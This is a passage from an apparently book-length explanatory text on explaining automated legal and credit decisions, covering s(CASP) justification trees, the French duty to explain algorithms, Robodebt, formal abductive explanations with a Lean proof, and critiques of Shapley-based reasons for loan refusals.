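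A real benefit calculation produces many intermediate amounts, most of which made no difference to the person concerned. This is largely the computational obstacle that Swartout met. If the agency printed every amount, it would fail the CJEU's test, so someone has to decide which to leave out. Catala's exceptions give some guidance, because an exception that applied is usually more informative than the dozens that didn't.

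### Justification trees in s(CASP)

The s(CASP) system uses logic programming, in which a programmer states rules and the computer searches for a way to derive an answer from them. It works backwards from the question, much as MYCIN did, and returns each answer with a justification tree showing the rules and facts that support it. This tree is a trace in the sense used above, because it gives no reasons for the rules themselves.

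*Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (2020) describes how s(CASP) puts the tree into words. By default, it turns each line into a stock phrase. For a version of our lender's rules, the output would be roughly:

```
'refuse' holds (for applicant), because
    'dti' holds (for applicant, and 47)
```

The programmer can make the output readable by replacing the stock phrases with better ones, such as "the applicant's debt-to-income ratio is 47%", and by choosing which lines to display. But the stock phrases, though ugly, follow the program exactly, while a programmer can attach the wrong sentence to a rule, which brings back Swartout's worry about prepared text.

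s(CASP) uses different words for two kinds of "not". When the program can prove that something is false, the output reads "it is not the case that". When it has merely failed to prove something, the output reads "there is no evidence that". Recall the applicant whom the software refused because the credit bureau had sent no figures for her cards. "There is no evidence that your card utilisation is 80% or less" would tell her what to send. A log with only `true` and `false` could not distinguish her from someone whose cards were over the limit.

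The system s(LAW) applies this method to legislation. *Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)* (2023) tests it on the criteria for admitting pupils to schools in the Madrid region. Legislation often gives an authority discretion to act, or uses a term that people can reasonably read in two ways, and the paper argues that ordinary logic programs cannot express this. s(CASP), however, can return several consistent sets of conclusions for the same facts. If a school may admit a pupil for special reasons but need not, one set contains the admission and another does not, and each set has its own tree.

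A tree of this kind shows the parents exactly where somebody had a choice, but not why the school chose as it did. If the school refused their child and sent only the tree for that refusal, every line would be valid, but the tree would give no reason for the line that mattered, the school's decision not to use its discretion.

### The French duty to explain algorithmic decisions

French administrative law comes closer than US credit law or the GDPR to requiring a trace. Parliament passed the main provision in 2016 as article L. 311-3-1 of the Code des relations entre le public et l'administration, which governs dealings between public bodies and the public. An administration that bases an individual decision on an algorithm must say so in the decision. On request, it must also disclose the algorithm's rules and the main features of how it applied them, unless a legally protected secret prevents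 this. According to Vie publique, a government information service, the duty also covers algorithms that only help an official decide, which makes it wider than the GDPR's.

The *Décret n° 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017) sets out what the person receives, in an intelligible form:

- how, and how much, the algorithm contributed to the decision
- the data it processed and where they came from
- its parameters and, where relevant, their weights, as applied to her situation
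- the operations it carried out

The last three items describe a good trace. The second of these requires the source of each figure, which our lender's log does not include. If the administration does not answer within a month, its silence legally counts as a refusal, which she can challenge.

A 2018 reform allowed administrations to take more decisions by algorithm alone, provided that the body responsible controls the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to her. Parliament added this condition through an amendment by the deputy Paula Forteza, *Amendement n° CL237* (2018). The Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, upheld the reform in June 2018 (decision 2018-765 DC), but interpreted its safeguards strictly. If a protected secret prevents an administration from disclosing how an algorithm works, no individual decision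 may rest on that algorithm alone. The same applies to an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the control and approval of the body responsible. When someone appeals to the administration, it must reconsider the case without relying exclusively on the algorithm.

US law requires a lender to give accurate reasons whatever model it uses, and French law bars a public body from leaving a decision to a program it can't explain. In theory, a benefits agency with a Catala program and a readable trace would be very well placed to comply.

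In practice the duty has had little effect. In *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes*, Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) first tried to exercise these and related rights by asking about fourteen algorithms, from one in a metro turnstile to one that estimates the risk of tax fraud. Six organisations answered on the substance. Five refused, and the sixth, the public employment service, sent the source code it used to prioritise jobseekers' emails.

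They then collected 163 rulings from June 2022 to August 2024 in which someone had relied on article L. 311-3-1. All but two concerned social benefits, mostly demands to repay money. One lawyer with a background in technology law represented the claimant in 90% of the cases. Only one ruling, from the administrative court of Cergy-Pontoise in December 2022, annulled a decision for failing to mention an algorithm.

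The courts usually reasoned that the decision did not rest on the algorithm, because it had only selected the person for a check and an official had then examined the file and decided that she owed money. This reasoning seems hard to reconcile with the CJEU's treatment of SCHUFA's score as a decision in itself. However, as Ducros and colleagues point out, the CJEU still distinguished the score from the bank's refusal, and claimants might do better to challenge the selection directly. In five rulings, the courts went further and faulted claimants for not proving that an algorithm was involved, although only the agency could have known.

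These cases also show that an accurate trace can omit what the person most wants to know. A trace of the repayment calculation would correctly list her income, the benefit and the excess. But it would start after the agency had opened her file, so it would omit the risk score that led an official to look at her rather than her neighbour.

### Rules that somebody translated wrongly

Even if the agency or lender provides a complete trace in which every step is valid, the trace doesn't show that the program contains the right rules. *Catala* reports that its designers found a bug in the official implementation of French family benefits while translating the same law into Catala. A machine-checked proof shows that the core steps of their compiler preserve the meaning of a Catala program, but no proof covers the translation from the French text to Catala.

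Language models can now do much of that translation. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger showed GPT-4.1 a few examples and had it translate French tax law into Catala, and 88.8% of the code was syntactically valid. The compiler rejects the rest, so it does little harm. Valid code that misstates the law is more dangerous, and the 88.8% figure doesn't measure how common it is. In the textbook translations that Zhang and colleagues tested, far more compiled than were faithful. We can't assume the same gap for tax law, and newer models narrowed it considerably, but it is a good reason not to read 88.8% as an accuracy rate.

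*Closing the Loop* proposes to catch some mistakes by checking properties that any correct version must have. For instance, a solver can search for a taxpayer whose computed tax is negative, and finding one proves that something is wrong. This works only for errors that lead to absurd results. It would not catch a programmer's omission of the card utilisation condition from R2, because no single refusal under the faulty rule looks absurd.

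Generating test cases is more promising for such errors. *CUTECat* (2024) presents a tool that runs a Catala program on one set of inputs, records each condition it meets, and then solves for new inputs that would make the program take another path. The tool produced hundreds of thousands of distinct cases from programs for real French and US laws in under seven hours of computing time. It would soon produce a case for the faulty R2 in which the program refuses an applicant with a 14-month history and almost nothing on her cards. A lawyer who compared this case with the written policy would see the mistake. The tool cannot make that comparison, and no lawyer will read hundreds of thousands of cases, so the agency still has to choose a sample.

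A refused person needs to be able to read the original rule to find the error. This applicant's trace would show `R2: 14 < 24` followed by the refusal, and nothing in it looks wrong. If R2 came from a statute and the trace cited the article, she or an adviser could see that the article also requires high card utilisation, which R2 omits, and she would have a strong case. If R2 is a private lender's internal policy, she has nothing to compare it with.

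### An unlawful rule, correctly applied

Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong even though its program did what the government wanted. From 2015 the government compared the income benefit recipients had declared to the welfare agency with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a yearly total, so the program divided that total evenly across the fortnights. If the result was higher than the income someone had declared, and they did not provide evidence to the contrary, the agency demanded money back.

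Take a woman who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and then claimed benefits for the other half. She truthfully declared no income while she was out of work. A trace for the first fortnight of her claim would have looked like this:

```
income for the year (tax office)      26,000
average per fortnight (26,000 / 26)    1,000
declared for fortnight 14                  0
undeclared income                      1,000
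result                                 OVERPAID
```

The total and the division are correct. The programmers had translated the government's policy faithfully, and a proof assistant would have accepted a proof that the policy led to this debt. But the law did not allow the government to establish a debt from an average alone. The government conceded this in the Federal Court in November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement in 2021, he said the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal".

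From this trace, the woman in the example could have seen that the program had counted A$1,000 in earnings for fortnight 14, when she knew she had earned nothing. She could not have learned that the method was unlawful, since that depends on the legislation and on what counts as evidence of a debt. Many recipients had even less information than the trace contains. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the Australian government, found that the agency's early letters were unclear and left out important information.

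A language like Catala might have made the problem harder to overlook. The division by 26 would have appeared directly beneath a provision about income in a fortnight, and any lawyer reviewing the code could have seen that the two did not match, though this would have helped only if the department had listened to the lawyer.

Discrimination is harder to detect from a trace than Robodebt's averaging. Suppose our lender chose the history requirement in R2 because it would exclude recent immigrants. Each of them would receive a correct trace that includes their short credit history but nothing about the lender's motive or the other applicants. To detect the discrimination, someone would have to compare many refusals or obtain the lender's internal documents.

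### Wrong data in a correct trace

Errors are common in credit files. In the US Federal Trade Commission's 2012 study, 1,001 consumers reviewed their reports from the three national bureaus with the researchers' help. About one in four found at least one error that could affect their credit score, and one in five had a report changed after disputing it. For about one in twenty, the corrections raised their score enough to put them in a better risk category, which can mean a cheaper loan. In 2024 the US organisation Consumer Reports had volunteers check their own reports, and 44% found at least one mistake. That figure is less reliable because people who suspect an error are more likely to volunteer, and nobody confirmed what they found.

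A refused person has a better chance than anyone else of catching an error of this kind, because she knows her own debts, but that chance depends on how much detail the trace gives. If it shows only 0.47 and she calculates 0.41, she won't know whether the lender made a mistake or defines income differently, perhaps before tax instead of after. Like Swartout's medical student, she would be unsure what the program meant by the term. A list of the debts behind the figure would let her tell, because she would recognise the loan she had repaid.

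Omissions are harder to notice, because a trace lists only the data the program used and the person affected has to realise that something is missing. A trace of GMAC's decision would have had no line showing Terry Fischl's Sears account in good standing, and he could have found the gap only by comparing a full list of the accounts GMAC considered with his own papers.

A modest strength of the lender's log is that its first line gives all three figures the engine loaded, including the 85% card utilisation figure that it never tested. If the credit bureau has understated the limit on one of her cards, the applicant can see from that line that 85% is too high and have it corrected before she applies again. Her notice would not prompt her to check this figure, because the reason it gives correctly mentions only her debts.

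## Explanations of learned models that come with a proof

A model trained on past loans has no human-written rules for a rule trace to list. But it gives a definite answer to every possible application, so people can prove statements about its answers. Researchers in formal explainability, notably Joao Marques-Silva and Alexey Ignatiev, have proposed using some of these statements as reasons for a single decision.

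Suppose our lender replaces R1 and R2 with a scorecard, one of the simplest models it could learn from its data. The scorecard awards points for four factors, and the lender approves anyone with at least 60.

| Factor | Maximum | Our applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 40 | 30 |
| Card utilisation | 30 | 5 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 4 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 10 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 47 |

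An applicant gets few points for her 85% card utilisation and 14-month credit history, and the lender refuses her. A trace of how the program added up her points would list all four factors, because the program used them all, but it would not show her which of them were enough to cause the refusal.

### Sets of factors that guarantee a refusal

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of the applicant's input values that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, gives the formal definition. Write v for her inputs, x for any possible inputs, and κ(x) for the model's decision on x. A set S of factors guarantees her decision if:

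> for every x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for each factor i in S, then κ(x) = κ(v)

S is an abductive explanation if it guarantees the decision and no smaller set inside it does.

On the scorecard, her scores for card utilisation and length of history together guarantee the refusal. An applicant with 5 points for utilisation and 4 for length of history could get at most 40 for payments and 10 for inquiries, for a total of 59. Neither score guarantees refusal alone, because with the maximum on every other factor, an applicant with her utilisation score would reach 75 and one with her length score would reach 84.

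A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of factors whose change can reverse the decision. Formally, a set Y can reverse it if:

> for some x, xᵢ = vᵢ for each factor i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ κ(v)

Our applicant has two contrastive explanations. Full marks for utilisation would raise her score to 72, and full marks for length of history would raise it to 63. Full marks for both payments and inquiries would bring it only to 59.

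*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proved that every abductive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. A hitting set shares at least one member with every set in a collection. If a set of factors S shares none with some contrastive explanation Y, changing only the factors in Y could reverse the decision, so S does not guarantee it. Conversely, if S contains a factor from every contrastive explanation, no change outside S can reverse the decision. Our applicant's contrastive explanations are {utilisation} and {length}, so her only abductive explanation is {utilisation, length}, the only minimal set that hits both.

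Under the lender's old rules, her debt-to-income ratio was one abductive explanation of the refusal, and her history and utilisation together were another. The definitions depend only on which inputs lead to which decisions, so they cannot identify the rule the engine applied.

### How a solver finds the set

We could check the scorecard by giving every other factor its maximum, but this fails for most learned models because a change that helps one applicant may hurt another. Marques-Silva describes the general method, which uses a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. The formula describes the model, fixes the factors in S at the applicant's values and requires a decision other than hers. Any solution is an application that matches hers on S but gets a different decision, which shows that S does not guarantee the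 refusal. If the solver proves that no solution exists, S guarantees the refusal.

The deletion algorithm uses this check to find an abductive explanation. It starts with every factor fixed and tries to free them one at a time:

1. Free payments. The best possible total is 40 + 5 + 4 + 8 = 57, still a refusal, so payments stay free.
2. Free utilisation as well. The best total is 40 + 30 + 4 + 8 = 82, so fix utilisation again.
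3. Free length of history. The best total is 40 + 5 + 20 + 8 = 73, so fix length again.
4. Free inquiries. The best total is 40 + 5 + 4 + 10 = 59, so inquiries stay free.

Utilisation and length remain. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the algorithm needs to check each factor only once. It never has to retest a factor it kept, because freeing more factors can only make more outcomes possible.

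Lean can check the result:

```lean
theorem refused (p i : Nat) (hp : p ≤ 40) (hi : i ≤ 10) :
    p + 5 + 4 + i < 60 := by omega

example : 30 + 30 + 4 + 8 ≥ 60 := by decide  -- utilisation alone
example : 30 + 5 + 20 + 8 ≥ 60 := by decide  -- length alone
```

The theorem covers every possible score for payments `p` and inquiries `i`. `omega` is a tactic for this kind of arithmetic. The last two lines show the set is minimal, because changing either factor alone can lead to approval.

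### The second reason on the notice

The first of the two methods in Regulation B's comments compares her with people who only just passed. Suppose their averages are as follows:

| Factor | Average of those who just passed | Our applicant | Points below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 36 | 30 | 6 |
| Card utilisation | 14 | 5 | 9 |
| Length of credit history | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 6 | 8 | none |

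This method ranks utilisation first and payments second. The abductive explanation consists of utilisation and length of history, and does not include payments.

If the notice lists utilisation and payments, the applicant may start with her payments. A perfect payment record would bring her to only 57 points, and she would be refused again. If it lists utilisation and length instead, both factors are part of the guarantee, but length is little use to her. She would need 17 of the 20 points for length to pass by improving that factor alone. People who just pass average only 6, so they evidently get approved without a long history. If she matched their averages for utilisation and payments and changed nothing else, she would have 36 + 14 + 4 + 8 = 62 points and get the loan.

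So better payments would help her only if she also lowered her utilisation. The abductive explanation leaves payments out because it is based on the best score anyone could get on the free factors, while the regulation's method uses what people near the pass mark usually get. The proof cannot show which comparison she needs.

When preparing the notice, the lender should be wary of replacing the regulation's method with a solver. A method that ranks a 2-point shortfall above a 6-point one hardly gives the "substantially similar" results that the CFPB's comments require, though it might resemble the second method in those comments if applicants in general have long histories. It could also leave out payments, which may well be a principal reason.

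The lender could avoid most of this risk by naming utilisation, payments and length, in that order. This list follows the first method's ranking, includes the whole abductive explanation and stays within the four reasons that the comments treat as useful. The lender could then add that a better payment record alone would not have been enough, which a solver can prove but the averages cannot support.

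### Changes that guarantee an approval

A contrastive explanation shows that some change to a factor would work, but not which change. Our applicant could raise her utilisation score from 5 to 17 and still be one point short. At 18 she would have exactly the 60 points she needs, but she could then lose the approval because of a single new inquiry.

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, propose a stronger statement that also specifies what must stay the same. Their algorithm first finds a contrastive explanation and an altered application that succeeds, then computes an abductive explanation of that success. If our applicant scored the full 30 for utilisation, she would need to keep only her 30 points for payments. Those two scores add up to 60, so she would pass whatever she scored for history and inquiries.

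This would strengthen the kind of counterfactual the CJEU suggested in CK's case. People usually reapply months later, when other entries in their file have changed too. Ignatiev and colleagues tested boosted trees, a common type of model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and found that on average 58% of features could take any value without affecting the promised result. For small neural networks the figure was 17%, or 22% when they searched for a more secure change.

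### Which models a solver can handle

Explanations for scorecards are easy to compute. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021) covers every model in which raising a factor never lowers the result, and its algorithms find an explanation in time linear in the model's running time. According to *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022), fast algorithms also exist for single decision trees and for naive Bayes classifiers, which combine the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent.

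Boosted trees and neural networks take more work. Ignatiev and colleagues explained 3,755 predictions on a laptop, using 21 public datasets with 7 to 60 features, or 27 on average. The means were:

| Model | Features in an abductive explanation | Time | Features in a contrastive explanation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, 50 per class | 9.0 | 1.5 s | 2.0 | 0.8 s |
| Neural networks, 24 hidden neurons | 19.7 | 0.24 s | 2.1 | 0.06 s |

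A lender with a boosted-tree model of about this size could therefore compute a proved explanation for every refusal. Computing one for a model with thousands of trees might take much longer.

The neural networks in this experiment were tiny, with at most 1,121 trained parameters. Marques-Silva sees no observable improvement on full abductive explanations of neural networks since the first experiments in 2019. Researchers have made more progress with a weaker guarantee, which covers only inputs close to the original. VeriX, a program that explains image classifiers this way, makes one verification query per feature (*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, 2025), so it needs many queries to explain an image. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (*FAME*, 2026) speed up the search by proving whole groups of pixels irrelevant at once. On a network that recognises traffic signs, their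 method took 7.4 seconds and left 322 features in the explanation, while VeriX+, an improved VeriX, took 185 seconds and left 338. They also produced the first such explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network.

This weaker guarantee is of little use to a loan applicant. Suppose we let each of our applicant's factors rise by at most 5% of its maximum. She could gain at most 5 points in total, reaching 52, which is still too low for approval, so the lender would refuse every application that close to hers. The minimal set of factors that guarantees the refusal is then empty, and the explanation lists no factors.

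On larger networks, the verifier often runs out of time. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) shows the effect in a small network that classifies breast tumours from nine inputs. The standard procedure puts three inputs in the explanation, one because the verifier found a counterexample (a change that altered the result) and two only because it reached its time limit. The paper's method lists unresolved inputs separately as "unknown", and it can find counterexamples in networks with hundreds of thousands of activation units. A lender needs the same distinction, since a factor that appears in a notice only because of a timeout might have had no effect on the decision.

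A lender that wants provable reasons can also choose a model that makes them easier to get. In a neural additive model, a small network turns each input into a contribution and the model adds the contributions, like a scorecard with curves instead of point bands. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) uses this structure to cut verification queries from one per feature to a number that grows logarithmically with the feature count. It also states that neural network verification does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models, so nobody can obtain such a proof for a large language model's decision.

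### Errors in the program that explains

An explanation from a solver can be wrong if the software that produced it has a bug. Marques-Silva points out that publicly available formal explainers have had bugs, citing a 2025 report on PyXAI, a program for explaining tree-based models. He wrote the report with Ignatiev and two others.

In PyXAI's *About the paper “Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers”*, the developers accept part of the criticism. A random forest decides by a vote among its trees, and PyXAI mishandled ties, so some of its explanations were wrong. The developers fixed the bug. They attribute the numerous other discrepancies to a different definition of an explanation. Their example is a model that recommends a medication to patients who are over 5 and either no older than 30 or unvaccinated. For an unvaccinated patient aged 25, their critics' definition gives one explanation,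 "age is 25". PyXAI gives two:

- The patient is over 5 and no older than 30.
- The patient is over 5 and unvaccinated.

A doctor who reads "age is 25" will see nothing wrong, but the longer explanations show that the model would also recommend the drug to a six-year-old. A loan applicant would similarly learn more from "card utilisation above 80%" than from "card utilisation of 85%". Both definitions can yield correct proofs, so a lender that advertises proved explanations should state which definition it uses.

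One way to avoid such bugs is to prove that the explainer itself is correct. *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI* did this in Coq for algorithms that explain monotonic models, and extracted a working program from the proofs. *Certified Enumeration of AI Explanations* (Contet, Defourné and Hurault, 2025) followed with a certified method for listing explanations of these models. These results suit scorecards well. For other models, an explainer could output a proof with each explanation, as in the Lean example, for an independent checker to verify.

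Even then, the proof is about a mathematical description of the model, which can differ slightly from the program the lender runs. In their neural network experiments, for instance, Ignatiev and colleagues counted a change of decision only if the scores differed by at least 0.0001. They checked the altered inputs their solver found by running them through the original model. Such a test can confirm that a particular change works, but no number of tests can confirm a guarantee over all inputs.

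### The criticism of Shapley values

Marques-Silva and his colleagues also argue that Shapley values, the most popular way of explaining models, give wrong answers. The best-known tool, SHAP, takes these values from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's expected output when that feature is learned, taken over every order in which the features could be learned. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) showed that a feature relevant to the decision can get a value of 0, and that an irrelevant feature can get a value above 0.

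Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a very small example. A model has two inputs, A and B, and all four combinations are equally likely:

| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When both inputs are 1, the output is 1. A alone guarantees this, since B makes no difference when A is 1. The Shapley calculation starts from the average output over all four rows, which is 0.75. If A is learned first, the expected output rises to 1, a gain of 0.25. If B is learned first, the expected output rises to 1.25, and learning A then lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. A's two effects cancel, so its Shapley value is 0. B adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its value is 0.25. B therefore gets all the credit, even though it could not have changed the output when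 A is 1. These values are exact, so more computing time would not change them.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), by the same group of researchers, addresses the objection that such examples are artificial. It argues from the number of counterexamples that Shapley values will mislead people about arbitrarily many models. This is a good reason not to trust the values blindly, but it does not establish how often they mislead people about the models that lenders use.

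Another reply is that Shapley values measure something different. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that a feature's Shapley value depends on the value function, the rule that assigns a worth to each set of known features, and that researchers disagree about which value function to use. *Null importance* (2026) likewise warns that a value of 0 does not mean that a feature contributed nothing. In the example, B's 0.25 correctly measures how learning B affects our expectations, but it misleads anyone who takes it as evidence that a different B would have changed the output, as a refused applicant probably would.

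The critics have also narrowed their claim. In 2023, *Explainability is NOT a Game* called Shapley values for explainability, and any tool based on them, "fundamentally flawed". Marques-Silva now blames the value function, not Shapley's formula. Létoffé and colleagues keep the formula but base the worth of a set of features on whether it guarantees the decision. If a set is worth 1 when it guarantees the decision and 0 otherwise, A gets 1 in the example and B gets 0.

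On our scorecard, this correction would give utilisation and length a value of one half each and payments zero. Ordinary Shapley values for the total score, measured against applicants who just passed, would equal the shortfalls of 9, 6 and 2 that the regulation's first method gives. The corrected values are better evidence of what guaranteed the refusal, but using them would take the lender further from a method the regulation expressly accepts. The criticism matters more for models in which features interact, as A and B do.

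### Long explanations and impossible applicants

Many abductive explanations are too long for a notice. The median was 8 features for the boosted trees that Ignatiev and colleagues tested and 15 for their neural networks. The solver does not rank these features, so the lender would need another method to choose the principal reasons. To shorten explanations, Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, require the set of features to lead to the same decision with high probability instead of always. If 95% of applicants with 5 points for utilisation fail, utilisation alone could explain our applicant's refusal at a 95% threshold. But the applicant might resemble the other 5%, and the percentage depends on which population the lender uses.

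Guarantees can also become longer, or different, because they cover people who could not exist. A solver that treats features as independent will include someone with no credit cards and a high card utilisation. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* shows that ignoring such connections between features can greatly increase the number of redundant explanations. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) adds background knowledge as a further premise of the proof, so that the solver can disregard impossible inputs.

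Suppose our applicant is 24 and the scorecard gives more than 15 points for length only to people with over ten years of credit history, which someone her age is unlikely to have. If we restrict the solver to histories a 24-year-old could have, she can get at most 15 points for length, for a total of 58. Length alone can then no longer reverse the refusal, so one of her two contrastive explanations relied on a credit history she could not have.

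The new limit also gives her a second abductive explanation. Utilisation and length still guarantee the refusal, and now utilisation, payments and inquiries do too, because 5 + 30 + 8 plus the maximum of 15 for length is 58. Her payment record was irrelevant before the new limit and is now part of a valid explanation, although neither the model nor her file has changed.

The deletion algorithm returns only one of these explanations, and the order of its tests determines which. If it frees payments first, as before, it returns utilisation and length. If it frees length first, it returns utilisation, payments and inquiries. A lender could choose the order that produces the more convenient letter, and a checker would accept the proof either way. Listing every explanation would prevent this, if there are few enough to list. Our applicant would see that utilisation appears in both, which makes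 it the safest factor to name first. Other decisions may have no common factor. *ExplAIner* (2026) constructs decision trees in which a decision has exactly two abductive explanations, with no feature in common.

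## Feature attributions and model internals as sources of reasons

A lender can also take its reasons from a learned model without proving anything about it. The usual tool is a feature attribution, which scores how much each input raised or lowered the model's output. The lender then reports the inputs that counted most against the applicant.

### How Wells Fargo researchers select reasons

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, describe such a procedure, which they developed at the US bank Wells Fargo. Their model predicts the probability that an applicant will default, and the lender refuses anyone above a threshold. The reasons come from four steps:

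1. Group features that measure much the same thing into factors. Three measures of overdue debt become one factor, for example.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Divide the gap between the applicant's score and the reference's score among the factors.
4. Report the factors with the largest shares.

The score is the log-odds of default, ln(p/(1 − p)), which rises with the probability p. If the model simply adds up its factors, like our lender's scorecard, each factor's share is the difference in its points. Division is harder when factors interact, because the effect of changing one then depends on whether another has already changed. Baseline Shapley values deal with this by averaging over every order in which the factors could switch from the reference's values to the applicant's. For two factors, with D for the declined applicant and A for the approved reference,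 the first factor's share is:

> ½ [f(D₁, D₂) − f(A₁, D₂)] + ½ [f(D₁, A₂) − f(A₁, A₂)]

The lender only has to run the model on mixtures of the two profiles. Five factors need 2⁵ = 32 runs.

Nair and colleagues tried this on a neural network trained on simulated data for 50,000 credit card customers. The lender refused anyone with a default probability above 25%. For an applicant at 29.4%, the length of her credit history accounted for 59.4% of the gap between her and the reference profile, which had a probability of 1.6%. Recent credit inquiries accounted for 36.2%, so the notice would give those two reasons. Before the features were grouped, inquiries in the past 12 months had a share of 31.2% and credit card inquiries in the past 24 months only 5.7%, although the two features largely overlap.

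The choice of reference profile can also change the reasons. According to Nair and colleagues, lenders commonly set the profile at or near the best value of every feature. Compared with the maximum on our scorecard, our applicant is 25 points short on card utilisation, 16 on length of history and 10 on payments. Her second reason would then be length of history, whereas it was payments when she was compared with people who only just passed.

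### When two factors matter only together

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine the Wells Fargo procedure, for which the bank has filed a patent application. They favour a reference close to the approval threshold, because a notice has to explain why the lender refused someone instead of approving her. They are less sure about how the procedure treats interactions, and give this example:

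| Factor | Effect on the log-odds | Baseline Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | +4, but only together with high utilisation | 2 |
| High card utilisation | +4, but only together with a short history | 2 |
| Late payments | +3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | +2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the utilisation figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If that figure was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

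Suppose she needs a reduction of 3.5 to be approved, and each factor can take only her value or the reference's. Correcting her utilisation would be enough, but correcting her late payments would not. Any abductive explanation from the solver would include her history and her utilisation, both of which the notice leaves out, plus one of the other two factors.

Lenders shouldn't necessarily rank factors by what each would change alone. Shanklin and colleagues also consider a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting one changes nothing, so both would rank as having no effect. Baseline Shapley values would again split a penalty of 4 into 2 and 2. The same shares can therefore come from a model in which she needs to fix only one factor and from a model in which she must fix both.

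A proof could confirm that the lender calculated the shares correctly and that no unreported factor had a larger share, but it could not settle whether halving a joint effect is the right way to choose principal reasons. The lender can find out which kind of model it has without a proof, by running the model again with only the utilisation changed. But it needs a proof if it wants to tell her that the change will work whatever happens to the rest of her file.

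### Measures of faithfulness that disagree

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model behaved for this applicant. Researchers have proposed many ways to measure this, and Shanklin and colleagues show that three published measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four features and a score of 20. Resetting one feature at a time to a baseline of zero lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations each give the features different weights, and therefore have a different top two:

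| Top two features | Error in predicting the single-feature effects (lower is better) | Score lost if only the top two remain (lower is better) | Score lost if the top two are removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does better on one of the two measures. The first predicts every single-feature effect perfectly, but its top two features alone preserve almost none of the score.

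Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures, though calculated correctly, test different claims, and that the general requirement of faithfulness does not determine which claim an explanation makes. "Card utilisation" on a notice could mean that the refusal depended on utilisation, or that utilisation was enough for a refusal. Regulation B's comments require the reasons to be accurate but do not specify which reading applies.

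Formal methods have an advantage here because nobody can prove a claim without first stating it exactly. An abductive explanation makes the strictest form of the second kind of claim. But a lender could also prove that its explanation scores well on whichever measure favours it, so the applicant's adviser would still have to ask why the lender chose that measure.

### Tests of commercial tools

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), published by the US research centre FinRegLab, reports the most detailed public test of tools for generating such reasons. Five companies' tools and four open-source ones each selected four features to explain the refusal of 3,000 credit card applicants. The models ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of features.

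One test was to find another applicant with nearly the same values on the four features. If the model approved that person, something other than those features must have mattered. For the complex models, tools that chose the features with the largest positive SHAP values did well, and the models approved only 4% of these similar applicants on average. LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex one's behaviour around the applicant, did much worse at 28%. Four features chosen at random gave 33%.

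Even good tools often selected different features. When two tools of the better type, SHAP, were applied to the same complex model and applicant, they had on average 1.8 of their four features in common. Grouping features into broader categories, as lenders usually do for their notices, raised this to about 2.3. Two LIME tools had on average 0.3 features in common.

The companies also tried to find changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. Their suggestions worked for 80% of applicants on average with the logistic regression and 27% with the neural network, even though the latter involved an average of 137 changes per person. One tool reached 98% on a boosted-tree model, but it needed 235 changes per person, and more than a quarter of them were outside the range the data showed for a single year. With the complex models, over a third of applicants were told to change none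 of the features that explained their refusal.

These 2023 figures have limits. Nobody knew the correct reasons, so Blattner and Spiess could only compare the tools with each other and with simple benchmarks. Many of the applicants were far from approval, and the study did not test how lenders turn features into the wording of a notice. Better tools might agree more often, but four reasons would still not be sufficient for a model in which hundreds of features each matter a little. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) reported that lenders, advocates and researchers were still debating whether reasons obtained in this way were good enough.

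### Advice that goes wrong outside the model

Even perfectly faithful reasons can mislead someone who acts on them. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, identify four assumptions behind such reasons:

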